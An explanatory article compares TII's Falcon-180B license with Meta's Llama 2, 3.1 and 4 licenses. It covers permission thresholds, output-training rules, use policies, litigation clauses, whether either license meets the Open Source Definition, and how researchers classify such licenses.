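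TII keeps tighter control over a service it runs itself. Its terms for the Falcon mobile app, effective November 3, 2025, forbid users to resell the app, exploit it commercially or use it to build competing services. Someone who only downloads a model's weights does not have to accept these terms.

The later licenses do not change Falcon-180B's terms. TII could apply the December 2024 license to the model, which would allow shared hosting, but in March 2026 its website still carried the September 2023 text, including Section 9.

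## How does it compare with the Llama 2 license, and is either one open source?

Like TII, Meta wrote its own license for an open-weights model in 2023. Seven weeks before Falcon-180B came out, Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters, under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023), or Llama 2 license. Under both licenses, most businesses can use the model free of charge, but some need permission first.

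| | Llama 2 license | Falcon-180B license |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 18, 2023 | September 2023 |
| Who must ask permission | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, for any use | Anyone who offers shared API access |
| Training other language models on outputs | Forbidden, except for Llama 2 and its derivatives | Allowed for purposes that comply with the use policy |
| Attribution | A copyright notice in a text file | Existing notices, plus a credit to TII in public statements about a Derivative Work |
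| Use policy | A long, detailed list | Four prohibitions, which TII may change |
| Effect of suing over the model | An infringement suit of any kind ends the whole license | A patent suit ends the patent license |
| Termination | Meta may terminate for any breach | No general clause |
| Governing law | California | Not specified |

### Who must ask permission

Meta's license restricts companies based on their number of users, while TII's restricts them based on what they do with the model, regardless of size. Under Meta's license, if the products and services of a company and its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users in the calendar month before Llama 2 came out, the company has no rights until Meta grants them, and Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion".

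Suppose a three-person startup runs one copy of a model and charges customers by the token. If the model is Falcon-180B, this is Hosting Use, and the startup must get TII's permission before it opens. If the model is Llama 2, the startup needs no permission because it had no users in June 2023. It must still follow Meta's use policy and probably must give customers a copy of the license.

Suppose a social network that had 800 million users in June 2023 wants its staff to use a model to sort complaints. It would need Meta's permission to run Llama 2, even though no outsider would have access, but it could run Falcon-180B without permission. If it also wanted to sell a shared API, it would need permission for either model.

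Because Meta fixed the date, a small company that later grows to a billion users keeps its right to use Llama 2, but a company that was over the limit in June 2023 and has since lost most of its users still has to ask Meta for a license. The license does not define a monthly active user or specify whether someone who uses two of a company's apps counts twice. It is also unclear whether a very large company needs permission after buying a startup that already uses Llama 2, since the startup had few users in June 2023 but the buyer had many. A cautious buyer would ask Meta.

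Both licenses make an exception for an "integrated end user product", but Meta's covers the recipient and TII's covers the provider. Under Meta's license, the social network could buy customer-service software containing Llama 2 without having to meet the size test. Under TII's, a company can sell similar software containing Falcon-180B without becoming a Hosting User. The shared phrase may mean that TII's drafters had read Meta's license.

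### Training other models on the outputs

Developers often train one model on another's answers, a technique known as distillation. Meta's license does not let users train on Llama 2's answers "to improve any other large language model", except models derived from Llama 2. A university that fine-tuned Falcon-7B on answers from Llama 2 would breach the license.

TII's May 2023 license allowed training on Falcon's outputs but treated the resulting model as a Derivative Work. It treated any model trained on that model's outputs the same way, so the terms carried over to each successive model. A company that trained a model on text from Falcon-40B would have needed TII's permission to sell that model, even if it contained none of Falcon's weights. Google's Gemma license similarly covers models trained on Gemma's outputs, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025).

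TII left this rule out of the Falcon-180B license. The most natural reading is that a separate model trained on Falcon-180B's outputs is not a Derivative Work, which offers a way around the hosting clause. The three-person startup could use Falcon-180B to generate training examples, train a smaller model on them, and sell shared access to that model without applying to TII. TII could reply that the smaller model is "derived from" Falcon-180B under the general definition, but it would have to explain why it deleted the express rule.

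### Attribution and use policies

The Llama 2 license requires little attribution. Anyone who distributes copies must include a short copyright notice in a text file, but a company can announce a fine-tuned version without mentioning Meta. TII's license would require the same announcement to include the credit to TII.

Meta's use policy is much longer than TII's. The version on Hugging Face, which follows the text of Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, covers military and nuclear uses, the operation of critical infrastructure, unlicensed legal or medical practice, spam, and passing off the model's outputs as human writing. None of these appear in TII's four prohibitions, although its ban on illegal use covers some of them. An electricity company that wanted a language model to help run its grid would have good reason to avoid Llama 2 but could use Falcon-180B if the law allowed.

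TII reserved more power than Meta to change its policy. TII's license binds users to the latest version, whereas Meta's incorporates the policy at a particular web address and does not expressly reserve a right to revise it. Meta does tell readers where to find "the most recent copy" of its policy, so it evidently expected revisions. Even so, a Llama 2 user would have a better argument than a Falcon-180B user for staying with the version they had accepted.

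### Lawsuits, termination and governing law

Suppose a publisher uses one of these models internally and then learns that the developer trained it on the publisher's books. If the publisher sues Meta, claiming that Llama 2 infringes its copyright, it loses its Llama 2 license the day it files. It could also lose that license by suing another company over that company's use of Llama 2. If it sues TII for copyright infringement over Falcon-180B, it keeps its license, because TII's clause applies only to patent suits and ends only the patent license.

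Llama 2 users must also compensate Meta if a third party brings a claim over their use or distribution of the model. TII requires this only of distributors who offer a warranty or take on similar obligations.

Meta may terminate the Llama 2 license of anyone who breaches any of its terms, without giving a warning or time to correct the breach. That user must then delete the model. The TII license has no such clause and describes its grant as perpetual and irrevocable, words that Meta's license does not use, so Falcon-180B users have stronger rights on paper. But Meta's license specifies that California law applies and that California's courts hear any dispute, so it is clearer which court would uphold a Llama 2 user's rights.

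### Meta's later licenses

*Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* points out that Meta's license for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, dropped the ban on using Llama to improve other language models. Developers could now train any model on Llama's outputs, but if they released that model, its name had to start with "Llama".

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) keeps this naming rule. It also requires people who distribute the model, or a product containing it, to display "Built with Llama" prominently. The Madrid firm had reason to keep "Falcon" out of its model's name, but with Llama 4 it would have to start the name with "Llama", as in "Llama-Tributo".

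The firm might not be able to use Llama 4 at all. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's terms have denied people and companies based in the European Union rights to the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text. People there may still use finished products that contain the models.

Meta kept the 700-million-user limit, the litigation clause and California law, but each new license counts users in the month before it takes effect. The Llama 4 license took effect on April 5, 2025, so it uses March 2025. A company that had 500 million users in June 2023 and 750 million in March 2025 can use Llama 2 without asking permission but must ask to use Llama 4.

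### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition lists the conditions a license must meet to count as open source. One condition bars discrimination against persons or groups. Another bars discrimination against fields of endeavor, so an approved license cannot restrict use by application domain, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains.

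The Llama 2 license does not meet the Open Source Definition, because Meta's policy bans whole fields of use, such as military work, and the size test excludes particular companies. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that the Open Source Initiative has also argued that Meta's Llama licenses do not satisfy the definition.

The Falcon-180B license is not open source either, because TII excludes a line of business, selling hosted access to a model, from the general license. The Acceptable Use Policy would disqualify the license even without the hosting clause, because the open source definition makes no exception for restrictions with a good purpose. For the same reason, TII's 2024 licenses are not open source, although they omit the hosting clause.

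Some researchers ask for more than an open source license. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people typically do not consider Llama open source because its license is restrictive and because Meta released code for running the models but not for training them. Falcon-40B would probably also fall short of this standard, even though it is under Apache 2.0. Almazrouei and colleagues list the models and 600 billion tokens of web data among TII's releases, but not the software TII used for training.

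### TII's labels and the charge of openwashing

TII called Falcon-180B "open access" at its launch, but its 2023 paper, by Almazrouei and colleagues, uses other labels. The abstract refers to a "permissive license", a table to a "Responsible use license", and an appendix to "restrictions related to responsible use". The conclusion lists Falcon-180B among materials available under "permissive open-source licenses". None of these passages mentions the hosting clause.

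"Permissive open-source" is wrong, and "responsible use" is accurate but incomplete. "Open access" is harder to judge because it has no settled meaning for AI models. Open Future found the term confusing, since it usually refers to academic articles that anyone can read for free. TII kept using "permissive" in its *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024), where the word was easier to defend because the license no longer restricted hosting.

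In October 2023, Open Future asked whether Falcon was openwashing, which means promoting something as open while restricting it in ways open source does not allow. It called Llama 2 "a prime case" because Meta described the model as open source. It wrote that Falcon followed a similar pattern, and feared that such releases would dilute the open source standard.

At the time, the charge of misusing the term "open source" was stronger against Meta than against TII, which had announced Falcon-180B only as "open access". But in TII's paper, published the next month, Almazrouei and colleagues called Falcon-180B "the best open-source model currently available", the same use of the term that Open Future had criticized Meta for.

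*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own computer, reports that members considered restrictive licenses permissive for most users in practice. Their reason was that the commercial limits are far higher than an individual or typical business is likely to reach. This defends Meta's 700-million-user limit well, but works less well for TII's hosting clause, which applies from the first customer.

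### Use restrictions as risk management

Open Future distinguished limits on harmful use from clauses that limit competition, which it found more controversial. It called use limits "a vital licensing innovation" and credited the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) project with making them prominent. Some supporters of open source reject use limits, while others see them as a way to share models and still manage the risks.

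The case for use limits is that a developer cannot take back published weights, so the license is one of its few remaining ways to forbid dangerous uses. Chae and colleagues add that a use policy is generally not enforceable unless the license incorporates it. They argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for one because it grants broad rights without conditions on use.

Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache 2.0 with a use policy, which is close to what TII had written in 2023. Their license differs from TII's by attaching the policy, so users have a fixed text, and by letting the licensor terminate the license of anyone who materially breaches the policy.

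In practice, developers often drop license restrictions when they reuse a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audited 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that in 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers removed restrictive clauses by using a permissive license. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) warns that websites hosting models would also struggle to make licensors enforce their own terms, and might have to judge for themselves whether someone had breached one of many differently worded licenses.

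The risk argument also supports only part of each license. Meta's size test doesn't keep Llama 2 away from a small group of criminals. TII's hosting clause could make misuse harder to stop, because it discourages shared APIs, whose operators can ban abusive customers.

### How researchers classify the licenses

Researchers now tend to put licenses like these in a separate category, but they have not agreed on a name for it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a popular ranking of language models, lists the Falcon-180B license and the Llama licenses under "Open Weights" and Apache 2.0 under "Open Source". *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) calls the Llama licenses "commercial". *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls them "AI-restricted", and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) groups them under "ML License".

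The Falcon-180B license would fit any of these groups, but a survey that relies on labels could miss it. *Don't Trust the Label* puts models whose license label is "unknown" or "other" in a separate category for absent or undeclared rights. TeeZee's version of the Falcon-180B chat model would fall into that category because its license is labeled "unknown".

Chae and colleagues measured how common such licenses are among the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of January 11, 2026:

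| License terms | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Permissive license | 61.4% |
| Custom license that includes a use policy | 17.8% |
| Gemma license with a separate use policy | 3.4% |

In total, 21.2% of the models had a use policy. This figure excludes Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but neither their model cards nor their licenses mention it.

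Chae and colleagues count one model under TII's Falcon 2 license as permissive. It arguably belongs with the custom licenses because the license makes TII's policy binding, but moving it would lower the permissive share only to 61.2%. Apache 2.0 alone covers 223 of the 500 models.
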